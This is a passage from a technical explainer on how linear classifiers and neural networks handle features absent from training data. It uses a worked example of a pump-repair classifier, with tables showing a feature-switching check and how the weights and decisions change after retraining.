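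Shrinking the weights also removes the uncertainty that would otherwise signal that a prediction depends on an untested feature. In the running example, the linear version of this prior gives (1, −1) a score of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, ignoring any uncertainty in the first weight, so the model predicts the wrong label with near certainty. The prior suits dead pixels but is a poor choice for a feature that may matter.

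### A check before deployment

The exposure measure shows which inputs leave the training span, but not how the classifier scores them. A direct check is to take an ordinary input, switch on one never-active feature and record how the score changes. People who understand the feature can then judge whether the change has a plausible sign and size. For a neural network, the check should start from several ordinary inputs, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For features that always moved together in training, such as the readings of two thermometers, the check should raise one and lower the other.

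A text classifier may have too many unseen words to check by hand. Counting how often each occurs in unlabelled incoming documents shows which ones to check first.

Consider a factory that uses a linear classifier to decide whether a pump needs repair (+) or not (−). The training records have vibration readings of 1 with label + and −1 with label −, measured relative to a normal level. Gradient descent from random initial weights has given vibration a weight of 1. Four other features were zero in every record, and the check gives these results:

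| Feature switched on | Change in score | What the engineers know | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record entered on a tablet | +0.6 | Irrelevant to the pump | Set the weight to zero |
| Leak alarm | −0.1 | Leaking pumps need repair | Collect counterexamples |
| Second vibration sensor | +0.3 | Works much like the first | Link the two weights |
| New type of oil | −0.4 | Nothing yet | Refuse to classify |

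All four changes are left over from the initial weights. The engineers find a record of a leaking pump that vibrated little, with a reading of −1, but needed repair. They add it to the training data and assume a correlation of 0.8 between the weights of the two sensors. A maximum-margin solver with this penalty gives vibration a weight of 1, the leak alarm 2, the second sensor 0.8, and the other two features zero. The decisions change as follows:

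| New pump | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration −0.3, entered on a tablet | 0.3 (repair) | −0.3 (no repair) |
| Vibration −0.5, leak alarm on | −0.6 (no repair) | 1.5 (repair) |
| Vibration −0.4, second sensor at 1 | −0.1 (no repair) | 0.4 (repair) |
| Vibration 0.5, new oil | 0.1 (repair) | An engineer decides |

The leak weight depends on one record and would have been zero if that record had been mislabelled, so the engineers should look for more leaking pumps. The second sensor's weight is still a guess, and labelled records in which the two sensors disagree would test it best.

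If the engineers later learn that the oil's true weight lies between −1 and 1, and the other weights are right, only pumps with the new oil and a score between −1 and 1 still need an engineer.
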